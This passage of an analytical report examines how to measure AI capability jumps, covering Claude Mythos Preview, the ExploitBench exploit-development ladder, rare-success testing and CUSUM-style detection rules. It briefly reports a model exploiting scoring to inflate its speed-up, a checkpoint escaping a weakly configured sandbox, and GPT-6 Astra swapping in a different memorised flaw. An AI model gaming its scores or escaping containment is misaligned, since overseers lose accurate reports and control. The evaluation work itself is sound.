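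The advantage in avoiding false alarms doesn't apply equally to every kind of flaw. When a flaw corrupts a program's memory, software can already confirm whether a crash is real, and all 112 bugs that Anthropic had earlier reported to Firefox using Opus 4.6 were genuine. The improvement would be largest for flaws that only a person can confirm.

A fair test of discovery would give Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 the same unscanned code and budget, and have reviewers check the reports without knowing which model wrote them. Comparing flaw counts from organisations in Glasswing with those from similar organisations outside it would also help. Until someone runs such a test, a jump in discovery remains plausible but unproven.

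### The general index

In April, Anthropic separately claimed that Mythos Preview scored above the nearly straight line that earlier Claude models had followed on the AECI, an index of general capability. The AECI is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, built from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

The position of that last point was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic checked its estimate by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the error bars for Mythos Preview remained large. Anthropic warned that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker.

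To measure acceleration, Anthropic split the line at an earlier model, fitted a slope to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Depending on where it made the split, this slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3. The wide range is roughly what a single step would produce. If progress had been steady and the last model was g months ahead, the ratio over the final t months would be about

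1 + g/t

A one-off jump worth six months of progress at the earlier rate would give a ratio of 4 if the split is at Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, and about 2.4 if it is at Opus 4.5, about four and a half months before. The ratio therefore doesn't show whether progress jumped once or sped up lastingly. Anthropic acknowledged it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue.

The distinction has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for AI that compresses two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that the bend in the line was not evidence of this:

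1. Staff who had worked on the advances said in interviews that people had made them without significant help from AI.
2. The bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it can't show how much the model itself will speed up research.
3. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic calculated that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.
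4. Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution shrank when Anthropic looked into them.

The first reason would settle the matter if it is right, but Anthropic kept the details secret and showed more of them only to outside reviewers. The second is logically correct, but it also means the index can't rule out a speed-up that has just begun. The third depends on an uncertain estimate of how much computing power limits research. If progress rises as a power of productivity, Anthropic's figures imply that a fourfold productivity gain speeds up progress by about 30%, but a different estimate could change that considerably. Mowshowitz suggests more simply that the bend appeared because Mythos Preview is larger than Opus and Anthropic had worked out how to train a model of that size.

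The sceptics' strongest point is that Anthropic's index compared Mythos Preview only with other Claude models. Ramez Naam converted its result to Epoch's public scale and found that Claude models had gone from trailing OpenAI's to narrowly leading them, but that progress at the frontier had not accelerated. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, cites Naam's chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* to argue that the model was not far off trend. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed whether Naam's conversion was meaningful.

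Point Estimate reached a similar conclusion with its own calculations:

| Measure | Mythos Preview's estimated lead over the trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, Claude models only | 5 to 7 months |
| ECI estimated from public scores | 1 month (−1 to 3.7) |
| The same, with SWE-bench Pro and other tests added and SWE-bench Verified removed | 2 months (0.3 to 4.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert academic questions, without tools | 1.2 months |
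| SWE-bench Pro | 3 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | 10 months |

Mythos Preview's largest lead is on the least trustworthy test, SWE-bench Verified. It scored 93.9%, about ten points above the apparent ceiling, so it must have passed more than 50 of the faulty problems. Memorization is an obvious possible explanation, though Anthropic says it wasn't the main reason for the improvement. The top score had also barely risen for almost a year, which lowered the trend and made any later rise look larger. The faulty problems could therefore hide progress at first and later help exaggerate it. SWE-bench Pro has a similar problem, since the model's 77.8% is higher than it could have scored by passing only the sound tasks.

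Mowshowitz argues that comparing Claude models with each other is still the right approach for forecasting. Earlier Claude models consistently scored lower on the ECI than their overall ability would suggest, so a Claude model that no longer does so is evidence of a change. This is a reasonable argument about Anthropic's progress, but a capability jump is measured against the best models from any developer, and on that comparison Marcus and Naam have the better case. Mythos Preview's general capability was probably one or two months ahead of the frontier trend and may have been exactly on it.

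Their case doesn't extend to cybersecurity, because exploit development could jump by seven months and scarcely move the general ECI.

### How long the jump stayed hidden

The detection delay, which is the time between a jump and the moment it shows up in a measure, varied with the observer and the comparison. Anthropic saw a leap over Opus 4.6 in its own tests before the announcement, and outsiders saw part of it in April, when a model first completed The Last Ones. The lead over GPT-5.5 was much harder to see. It disappeared from public comparisons at the end of April and began to reappear when AISI tested the newer checkpoint in May. Its size was not published until 11 June, six weeks after the apparent tie and about nine weeks after the announcement. The lead was seven months, so the delay from the announcement was nearly a third as long as the lead itself.

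Saturated tests hid that lead because even accurate results for the finished model could barely show it. The early checkpoint led to a different error. AISI measured it correctly, but people treated its scores as those of the version Anthropic's partners were using. Harder tests would have fixed the first problem but not the second, which people could have avoided by labeling each score with the exact version tested. The general index could not have shown the jump, however long people waited.

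It is also unclear how much the jump matters against well-defended targets. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a separate test, outside evaluators found that an early checkpoint could escape from a sandbox with known weaknesses but did not discover a new way out of a properly configured one with up-to-date patches. AISI has said it will add active monitoring and incident response to future ranges, which would make them harder and more realistic.

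## Tests that keep room at the top

Harder tests eventually showed how far ahead Claude Mythos Preview was at developing exploits, but hard tests don't stay hard for long. ExploitBench clearly separated the leading models in May 2026, but by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it. Test makers have several ways to keep headroom for longer, or to get information from a test that has no headroom left. These methods differ a good deal in cost and in how they fail.

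### Credit for partial success

A pass-or-fail test of a long task reads zero until a model completes every step. A graded test gives credit for the steps in between. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, did this for attacks on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. They divided an attack into 16 steps, which form five tiers:

1. Run the faulty code (2 steps).
2. Make the faulty version misbehave in a way that the repaired version doesn't (3 steps).
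3. Gain limited control of memory inside V8's sandbox (4 steps).
4. Gain control of memory outside the sandbox (5 steps).
5. Take over the process and run code of the attacker's choice (2 steps).

The test covers 41 flaws that V8's developers have since fixed. For each one, the model gets the fix, a short description and 300 turns, each consisting of some thinking and one use of a tool. Software checks the harder steps with secret values that change between rounds, so a model gets no credit for a memorized address or a false claim of success. Each model makes three attempts per flaw, and a step counts if any attempt achieves it.

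For some of the models, the table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each tier on. The last tier counts only attacks that ran code of the model's choice.

| Model | Ran the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Control outside it | Full takeover | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
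| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

A test that counted only full takeovers would have given zero to all eight publicly available models in the ExploitBench study, although Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox on 16 flaws and Haiku 4.5 on none. A test that stopped at triggering the flaw, as several earlier ones did, would have put Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5 by 37 flaws to 27, but outside the sandbox its lead was 21 to two. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit test was hard enough to capture what it could do. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, but the benchmark's developers checked the results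 and transcripts.

The steps vary widely in difficulty. Four of the nine models mostly stopped after triggering the flaw, and another four stopped at the sandbox. Once outside the sandbox, Mythos Preview went on to a full takeover on 18 of 21 flaws. An average over all 16 steps weights them equally, so running code of the attacker's choice, the step that matters most to a victim, adds about six points out of 100. The counts for each tier are therefore more useful than the average.

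Results also depended on the software around the model. In a second set of runs, Lee and Brumley's program reminded models to submit their work and to continue if they stopped early. GPT-5.5 then gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical errors ended more of its runs. Mythos Preview went from 18 full takeovers to 16, though Cheng and colleagues count 21 when they pool both sets of runs. Changing the reminders or the number of attempts between two model releases could look like a jump in capability or hide one.

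### A perfect score after 109 days

Lee and Brumley's paper appeared on 15 May 2026. OpenAI announced Astra's perfect score 109 days later, on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). At the launch two days after that, OpenAI reported scores of 78.5% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70% for Claude Opus 5. These percentages aren't comparable with the counts in the table. Gooding explains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the score pools the steps a model achieved over five attempts per flaw, whereas Lee and Brumley used three.

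Memorization may have improved Astra's results, because the flaws were old enough for descriptions of them to be in its training data. Gooding reports that in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws in Chrome releases from June to August 2026. On this test, Astra's full-takeover rate was 39.0%, compared with 5.5% for Sol.

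According to a footnote in OpenAI's launch report, the test's 300-turn limit had held Sol back, and Sol scored 11.5% with fewer limits. This score reduces Astra's lead from 2.4 units of capability to 1.6 on an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1. If each flaw counts as one observation, the remaining gap is about two standard errors, so a large improvement is likely but its size is very uncertain. Some of the 20 flaws may not allow a full takeover at all, according to the same footnote, which would put the highest achievable score below 100%.

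Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during this test. A ladder whose top step is taking over one process gives no extra credit for this. Adding intermediate steps helps testers see progress before the first full success, but it doesn't help them measure further progress once a model has reached the top step.

One remedy is to include tasks that nobody expects a current model to solve. Gooding reports that Irregular, a security lab, gave Astra and Sol 226 challenges from its FrontierCyber test. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, but neither solved any of the seven in the highest tier. That leaves room for a later model to show improvement, though seven tasks are too few to show how weak Astra was at them, since a model that solves 35% of such tasks would still fail all seven about 5% of the time.

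In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts at long attack scenarios, against 27% for Sol. The gap was much smaller on the lab's easier Atomic Challenges, because both models were already good at many of them.

### Successes too rare for an ordinary test

Headroom is of little use if every model scores zero. One way to see progress there is to repeat each task many times. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the number of attempts needed for a probability c of seeing at least one success is

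N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

If a model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, it takes 2,995 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If all 2,995 fail, the true rate is probably below 0.1%.

Comparing two models takes many more attempts. A normal test would not detect a rise in success rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. On an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1, that rise is a gain of 0.69 units, or about 15 months of progress at the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues estimated. A tester needs about 23,500 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A short programming exercise might cost a few cents per attempt, but at Mythos Preview's $204 per attempt on ExploitBench, even 2,995 attempts at a single flaw would cost about $611,000.

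Shengding Hu and colleagues built a method called PassUntil on this idea in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023). The tester keeps sampling answers until a chosen number r of them pass, then divides r by the number of attempts to estimate the pass rate. The relative error is about 1/√r, so ten successes give the rate to within about a third. At a true rate of 0.1%, ten successes would take around 10,000 attempts.

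With this finer measurement, Hu's team found that small models that seemed unable to do a task were improving steadily. They extrapolated from these models to predict how well a model with 2.4 billion parameters would write code, before they trained it, and reported a deviation of 0.05%. But on some tasks, success rose faster than the usual scaling curve allows, so a forecast from that curve would have been too low.

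The method depends heavily on accurate marking. If the checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000, a model with no ability will appear to succeed 0.1% of the time. Multiple-choice questions are useless for measuring such low success rates, because lucky guesses would far outnumber real successes. The success rate on one task is also a poor guide to the rate on others, so the tester has to repeat the procedure for every task of interest.

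Some unwanted behaviours are rare across many users' requests. Each request has its own probability of producing such behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found that the highest probability in a set of requests grows predictably with the size of the set. This let them forecast for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

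The method uses −log(−log p), where p is the probability that a request produces the behaviour. The largest values of this quantity rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, the tester can calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities without ever seeing it happen.

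Such a forecast is about a model that already exists. It also assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones, which is not true when attackers keep refining their prompts.

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples of one task, can give an early sign of what the next model will be able to do. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would, and that using more examples makes it appear in even smaller ones. Suppose an ability appears after 10,000 examples in a model trained with one unit of computation, after 1,000 in a model trained with two units, and after 100 in a model trained with four. If the pattern continues, a model trained with eight units would need only about ten examples, few enough to fit in a prompt.

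They tested the idea on four benchmarks where the leap had already happened, using only the smaller models to make the prediction. In some cases they could accurately predict whether models with up to four times as much training computation would have the ability. The method gives useful but limited warning. It requires access to the model's parameters, and it needs training examples for the ability, so it can't reveal one that nobody has thought of. A new training method could also make the extrapolation wrong.

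### The best of many models and attempts

Most published scores come from one model on one run. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, asked how much better existing models could do if people combined them well. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks and estimated two kinds of improvement:

- Choosing the most suitable model for each question raised the average score from 82.4%, for the best single model on each benchmark, to 88.8%.
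- Running all the models ten times, with a perfect judge to pick out a correct answer whenever there was one, raised it to 95.2%.

The study reports these gains as error reductions of 54% and 82%, which are averages of the percentage reduction on each benchmark. This method gives nearly saturated tests a lot of influence. A rise from 95.1% to 99.3% on one C++ programming test counts as an 86% reduction, while a rise from 35.8% to 49.1% on the harder BigCodeBench counts as 21%. The two reductions are 36% and 73% when calculated from the average scores. The title's claim that benchmarks "miss 82% of model performance" is much too strong.

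The correction for luck is more valuable. Anyone who picks the best model for each question from a few noisy runs will tend to pick lucky ones. With L equally good models and G runs each, the resulting overestimate is about

σ√(2 ln L / G)

where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. Suppose 21 models each have a 50% chance on every question. The best result among them over ten runs will average 79%, although no way of choosing between them could really beat 50%. Fowler and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. They extrapolated the overestimate to an unlimited number of runs, and they fitted a statistical model of question difficulty, topic and each model's strengths. On their real data, the overestimate of accuracy averaged only 1.2%, though it was larger on some benchmarks.

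The figures for repeated attempts depend on the perfect judge, which the calculation treats as free. On GPQA Diamond, which gives four options per question, the judge needed only one answer from each of the 21 models to reach a score of 100%. But 21 random guesses would include the right option 99.8% of the time, so the score could be entirely due to the judge. A perfect judge is a more realistic assumption in programming, if the user has good tests to run. Even there, repeated attempts are expensive. They raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 40.8% to 74.2%, but the average cost rose from $2.61 to $122.89. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which develops software for choosing between models, so they have a commercial interest in finding that such choices bring large gains.

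The study still suggests a good comparison for new models, which is to check whether they solve tasks on which all 210 earlier attempts failed. Solving those tasks is a stronger sign of a new ability than setting a record, because a model can set a record just by reliably solving tasks that older models, between them, already solved on some attempts. That reliability may be very useful to customers. The tester needs to collect the earlier attempts before the new model arrives and give the new model no more tries per task than each old one had.

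### Scores without a fixed maximum

Some tasks have no perfect answer, so scores on them can keep rising long after a pass mark would have stopped distinguishing between models. In one such task, Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model and asks them to make the program run faster. Three successive Claude models achieved speed-ups of 16.5, 34 and 52 times.

Ratios are usually a better measure of speed-ups than minutes saved, because each further improvement has to come from a program that is already fast. If a training run first took an hour, speed-ups of 16.5, 34 and 52 times would cut it to 3.6, 1.8 and 1.2 minutes. The last two models look almost equal in minutes saved, but in ratios the second model doubled the first's result and the third improved on the second's by about half.

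A score with no maximum on paper can still have a ceiling in practice. If a fraction f of the original running time is impossible to reduce and the model makes the rest k times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

If f is 1%, the speed-up can never exceed 100. The rise from 34 to 52 would then mean that the model had made the improvable part 2.1 times as fast as before, although the overall score rose by only 53%. The same compression happens near 100% on an ordinary test, but here it is harder to notice because nobody knows where the limit is.

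A score measured in money has a similar problem. Cheng and colleagues had models steal simulated funds from 12 blockchain programs, and Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. It exploited all 12 programs, so a stronger model could beat its score only by taking more from the same ones.

Cheating can distort results more on an open scale than on a pass-or-fail test. In some of Anthropic's trials, a model exploited the scoring and inflated its speed-up. On a pass-or-fail test, one dishonest pass in ten trials adds at most ten percentage points to the score. On an open scale, if nine honest trials each give a speed-up of 30 times and a tenth gives 300 through cheating, the average rises to 57, nearly double, while the median stays at 30. Testers should therefore report the median and have someone read the transcript of any exceptional result before it goes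 on a chart.

### Problems nobody has solved

Two projects test models on problems that have no published answer. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set uses open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. First Proof uses ten questions that a group of mathematicians had answered in their own research but not published. They posted the questions in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Known answers make marking easier and guarantee that a solution exists. Failure on an open question is weaker evidence of a model's limits, because the question may have no solution that anyone could reach.

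Either kind of problem works as a test only once, because later models may train on the solution. Even a brief announcement of the result can help them. Once a conjecture is known to be false, for example, a model no longer spends effort trying to prove it.

Using up problems also distorts comparisons over time. Suppose a set has 100 open problems and the first model solves the 20 easiest. A better model then gets the remaining 80 and solves 12. Its success rate looks worse, at 15% rather than 20%, even though the first model couldn't solve any of those 12. Organisers can avoid this by giving each fresh batch to old and new models together, provided they divide the problems at random and keep the later batches sealed. That works for unpublished questions such as First Proof's, but Erdős's questions are public, so anyone can solve one at any time.

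The batches are also small and slow to mark. In a batch of 25, a rise from 20% to 40% is only 1.6 standard errors. Specialists may need weeks to judge a proof unless it is in a form that a computer can check. Unsolved problems are therefore a poor way to measure how quickly models are improving, and are best used to establish that a model can do something new.

### What solved tasks can still reveal

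Testers who run out of money or time for harder tasks may still learn something from tasks that every model passes. The October 2026 study *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested how well correct solutions to easy tasks predict a newer model's capability on hard ones. It made predictions for eight new models in each of two periods, late 2025 and early 2026, using the seven or eight models from the previous half-year.

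The researchers measured capability on the hard items with the same kind of S-shaped relation that underlies the ECI. The tests covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

The table compares the mean squared error of four ways of reading the transcripts with that of a baseline that assigned every new model the average capability of the earlier ones.

| Method | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity | Average |
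|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Simple text features, such as length | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Text embeddings (numerical summaries) | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.69 | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| A language model scores each transcript alone | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| A language model compares transcripts in pairs | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Pairwise comparison reduced the squared error 5.3-fold. In units of capability, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.3. The improvement over the baseline was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. The baseline is also easy to beat, because new models are usually better than the previous half-year's average. A simple trend line would have been harder to beat.

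The researchers next removed parts of the transcripts to find which parts held the useful information. In mathematics and coding, no single third of a transcript was essential. But hiding the model's reasoning made the error three to four times larger in coding, cybersecurity and science. This is a practical problem because developers of closed models often hide the reasoning. Still, in a separate coding test where the researchers hid every model's reasoning, pairwise comparison beat the baseline for all six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

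The method greatly underestimated the first reasoning models. When the researchers applied it to mathematics results from early 2025, its squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five of the first reasoning models. It placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, four to six times its typical error in the main experiment. Deleting the reasoning text from their transcripts reduced the squared error to 3.37, still far above that for the ordinary models.

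Greater capability alone doesn't seem to have caused this. In the main experiment, the error did not grow as new models moved further above the earlier ones. But the new models worked differently from the ones in which the judge had learned to recognize skill.

A tester can turn this weakness into a signal by keeping a small set of hard tasks. In early 2025, results on such tasks would have been two or three units above the prediction from transcripts. A gap that large suggests a new kind of model has arrived, even if it doesn't explain what changed. Transcripts can therefore supplement hard tasks but are a poor replacement for them.

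### A specimen suite

Timing humans on the same tasks for comparison is often the most expensive part of a hard test. Two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of writing the tasks. ExploitBench avoids this expense because software scores every step and the results don't depend on human times.

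A suite for one field, such as software security, could combine the designs like this:

| Part | Size | Progress it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded ladder | 40 tasks, 3 attempts each | Steps towards a first full success | The top step fills up |
| Fresh tasks, marked in the same way | 20 every three months | Gains that don't come from memory | Small sample |
| Repeated short tasks | 5 tasks, 3,000 attempts each | Success rates of about 0.1% | Needs almost perfect marking |
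| Open-ended improvement | 3 tasks, 10 attempts each | Gains beyond any pass mark | Cheating and hidden limits |
| Sealed problems | 25 per batch | Work that has no published answer | Slow to mark, usable once |
| Transcripts of solved tasks | Taken from the ladder | Differences between models with equal scores | Fails on new kinds of model |

At Mythos Preview's price per attempt, the ladder and one set of fresh tasks would cost about $37,000 per model. Testing the two previous record-holders at the same time, with the same software and turn limits, would bring the total to about $110,000. If a short task costs 50 cents per attempt, the 15,000 repeated attempts add $7,500 for each model. Timing people on five long tasks, enough to roughly convert scores into hours, would add a one-time cost of around $100,000. These figures exclude pay for the experts who write tasks and mark proofs, which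 is probably the largest remaining expense.

The suite needs an owner who doesn't develop models and who keeps the fresh tasks and sealed problems away from those who do. The owner also has to start on harder tasks well before models solve all the current ones. A reasonable time to start is when the best model fully succeeds on about 40% of the ladder. ExploitBench was already past that point when it appeared, since Mythos Preview had achieved full takeovers on 18 of the 41 flaws, or 44%. OpenAI's newer set of 20 flaws was close to it from the start, with Astra at 39%.

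## Deciding quickly whether a jump is real

A test with enough headroom can show a jump on the day a model is released. But one high score could also come from luck, leaked questions or a change in the software around the model. Results from more models and more tests will show whether the jump was real, but waiting for them delays any response. Any detection rule therefore has to balance faster detection against the risk of false alarms.

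### A doubled rate in simulated data

Ho and colleagues measured both on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had accelerated. In a typical set-up, they created 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over ten years. Capability rose at a constant rate until the start of 2027, then rose faster, while benchmark difficulty kept rising at the old pace. Random noise moved models off the capability trend by about 0.05 units, or one month of progress. They tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores below 5% or above 95%.

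The detection rule estimated each model's capability from the remaining scores alone. It then fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models' estimates, placing the bend at the date that gave the best fit. It reported an acceleration if the slope after the bend was more than a set multiple of the slope before it.

With moderate noise and all models accelerating, the rule found a doubled rate of progress within two to three months. The delay depended on three things to very different degrees:

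- **Noise.** Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.
- **Breadth.** The rule was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.
- **Size.** It found a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or an eightfold one.

A simple calculation predicts well how noise affects the delay in detecting an acceleration. After an acceleration, the gap above the old trend grows in proportion to time. The evidence from each model grows with the square of that gap, and the number of models also grows in proportion to time, so the total evidence grows with the cube of time. The total is also inversely proportional to the square of the noise. The delay should therefore be proportional to noise to the power of ⅔, so eight times the noise should make it four times as long. By the same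 reasoning, halving the noise in each estimate shortens the delay by 37%, while doubling the number of models shortens it by only 21%.

According to the calculation, a larger acceleration should also be much quicker to detect, but in the simulations it wasn't, possibly because of saturation. The simulated benchmarks didn't get harder any faster, so models improving at eight times the old rate would soon have scored above 95% on most of them, and the simulation discarded those scores.

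Real accelerations may be harder to detect than these results suggest. The published formula adds noise only to models released before the bend. If the simulation did the same, the new trend had unrealistically little noise.

The rule's main weakness is its false alarm rate. On data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Recent slopes are very unreliable because they are based on few models. Suppose progress continues at 0.55 units a year and two frontier models appear a month apart, each with noise of 0.05 units. The slope between them will be more than double the true rate 26% of the time. With three models spread evenly over three months, that falls to about 3%. But the rule also searches for the date that gives the best bend, which makes a false alarm more likely.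 Ho and colleagues recommend using the rule only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

### The break in 2024

When they ran the same rule on real scores from 2023 onwards, the best-fitting break was in April 2024, when the rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. They required a ratio of 2 to report an acceleration, so the rule would not have flagged this break.

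Doing so would probably have been wrong. The doubling time of METR's time horizons had fallen from seven months to four, a ratio of 1.75, and a fit that included the sparse pre-2023 data gave about 1.7 in mid-2024. A threshold of 1.5 would have caught all three but would also have raised the false alarm rate above 38%.

The fit used more than a year of later scores. An analyst who extended the old line at the start of September 2024, five months after the estimated break, would have had little reason to distrust it. The models that then pulled away from the line were all reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI released that month. The estimated break may fall before that release because the two parts of the line have to meet. If the frontier jumped in September, a bend some months earlier can fit the points on both sides better than a bend on the day of the jump.

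Even with hindsight, people disagree about what kind of change this was. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) explains METR's time horizons as the sum of two S-shaped curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. In its fit, base models improved fastest just after the first reasoning model appeared, and the gains from reasoning would soon slow too. On this account, 2024 brought a large one-off gain spread over a couple of years, and progress will level off unless there is another breakthrough as large.

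The paper judges its curves by how well they match the data used to fit them. That is weak support for a forecast, because the lower half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential. The paper appeared in February 2026, and the plateau it predicted had not arrived by September, when GPT-6 Astra's ECI was still slightly above a trend of 14 points a year. The plateau could still come.

### How often an alarm is right

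A false alarm rate of 38% doesn't mean that 62% of alarms are correct. That share depends on how common real accelerations are. Suppose they are present in 10% of periods and the rule catches 90% of them. In 1,000 periods:

- 100 contain a real acceleration, and the rule reports 90 of them.
- 900 do not, and the rule reports 342 of them anyway.

Only 90 of the 432 alarms, or 21%, are right. That share would rise to 42% at the lowest false alarm rate in the simulations (14%) and fall to 16% at the highest (54%). If real accelerations were present in 30% of periods instead of 10%, half the alarms would be right even with a false alarm rate of 38%.

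In this example, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. An alarm raises the probability of an acceleration from 10% to 21%, while no alarm lowers it to under 2%. Anthropic relies on this asymmetry in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which uses the speed of overall progress as a way to rule out AI-driven acceleration, since a speed-up caused by AI should show up in overall progress. If there is an alarm, its cause still has to be investigated.

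Masking weakens this use of the rule most. If saturated and missing tests cause the rule to miss half of real accelerations, the chance that one has occurred when the rule flags nothing is 8%, more than four times the chance without masking.

The 10% and the 90% are assumptions, and nobody has a long record from which to estimate them. Testing a rule on past releases gives some idea of how often it raises false alarms. Anthropic refitted its capability index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. Companies that use such rules should publish how many alarms these tests produce, because a new alarm is weak evidence of a real jump if five of the last six models would have set off the alarm too.

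### Adding up small surprises

Ho and colleagues call their own rule ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, which checks after every new observation whether there is enough evidence to stop. One classic method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for monitoring factory production. It adds up deviations that would be unremarkable individually.

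To look for a step in level, an analyst does the following each month:

1. Forecast the reading from the earlier trend, and express the difference between the real reading and the forecast in standard deviations. Call this x.
2. Subtract an allowance equal to half the step worth detecting. For a step of one standard deviation, the allowance is 0.5.
3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
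4. Report a jump when the total exceeds a threshold, here 4.

A change in slope needs a different version of the rule, because the gap above the old trend keeps growing. Suppose the rate doubles from 14 to 28 ECI points a year. If one standard deviation is 2 points, roughly the uncertainty of recent frontier estimates, the gap grows by about 0.6 standard deviations a month. The analyst keeps a separate total for every month in which the change might have begun. In each total, the expected gap g is 0.6 in the first month, 1.2 in the second and so on, and each reading adds g × (x − g/2). The rule reports a change when the largest total exceeds the threshold. If g were always 1, this rule would be the same as the step version.

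The table applies each version to an invented series in which the change happens in month 5.

| Month | Step in level: x | Running total | Doubled rate: x | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 1.6 | **4.4** | 2.2 | **5.0** |

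No reading in either series exceeds 2.33, a threshold that a reading would pass by chance 1% of the time. A rule that tested each month separately against that threshold would not have flagged any of them. But both totals pass 4 in month 8. On the second series, the step version would have reached only 3.8 by then.

In month 8, the analyst still can't tell whether the change is a step or a slope, because the two versions both reach 4.4 on the first series. If the next two readings are both 1.5, the step total rises to 6.4 and the best slope total falls to 4.1. These totals are logarithms of likelihood ratios, so the gap of 2.3 would mean the data favour a step by about ten to one.

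The threshold controls the trade-off. The next table uses a standard approximation for the step version with monthly readings.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a step of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 years | 4.4 months |
| 3 | 10 years | 6.4 months |
| 4 | 28 years | 8.3 months |
| 5 | 78 years | 10.3 months |

Raising the threshold by one unit adds about two months of delay and cuts the false alarm rate to roughly a third. The slope version has a different false alarm rate at the same threshold, so an analyst would have to set its threshold separately by simulation.

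False alarms would be more frequent in practice than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, the analyst doesn't know the old trend exactly. If the true rate were 0.67 units a year, the top of Ho and colleagues' interval, a forecast based on 0.55 would fall behind by nearly 3 ECI points a year without any change in the rate, and CUSUM would eventually report a jump. Second, monthly readings of the frontier aren't independent, because one record may stand for months and every reading in that time includes the same error. Taking one reading per record-setting model largely avoids this problem, but then a rule that needs four readings has to wait for four new records.

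### Watching many fields

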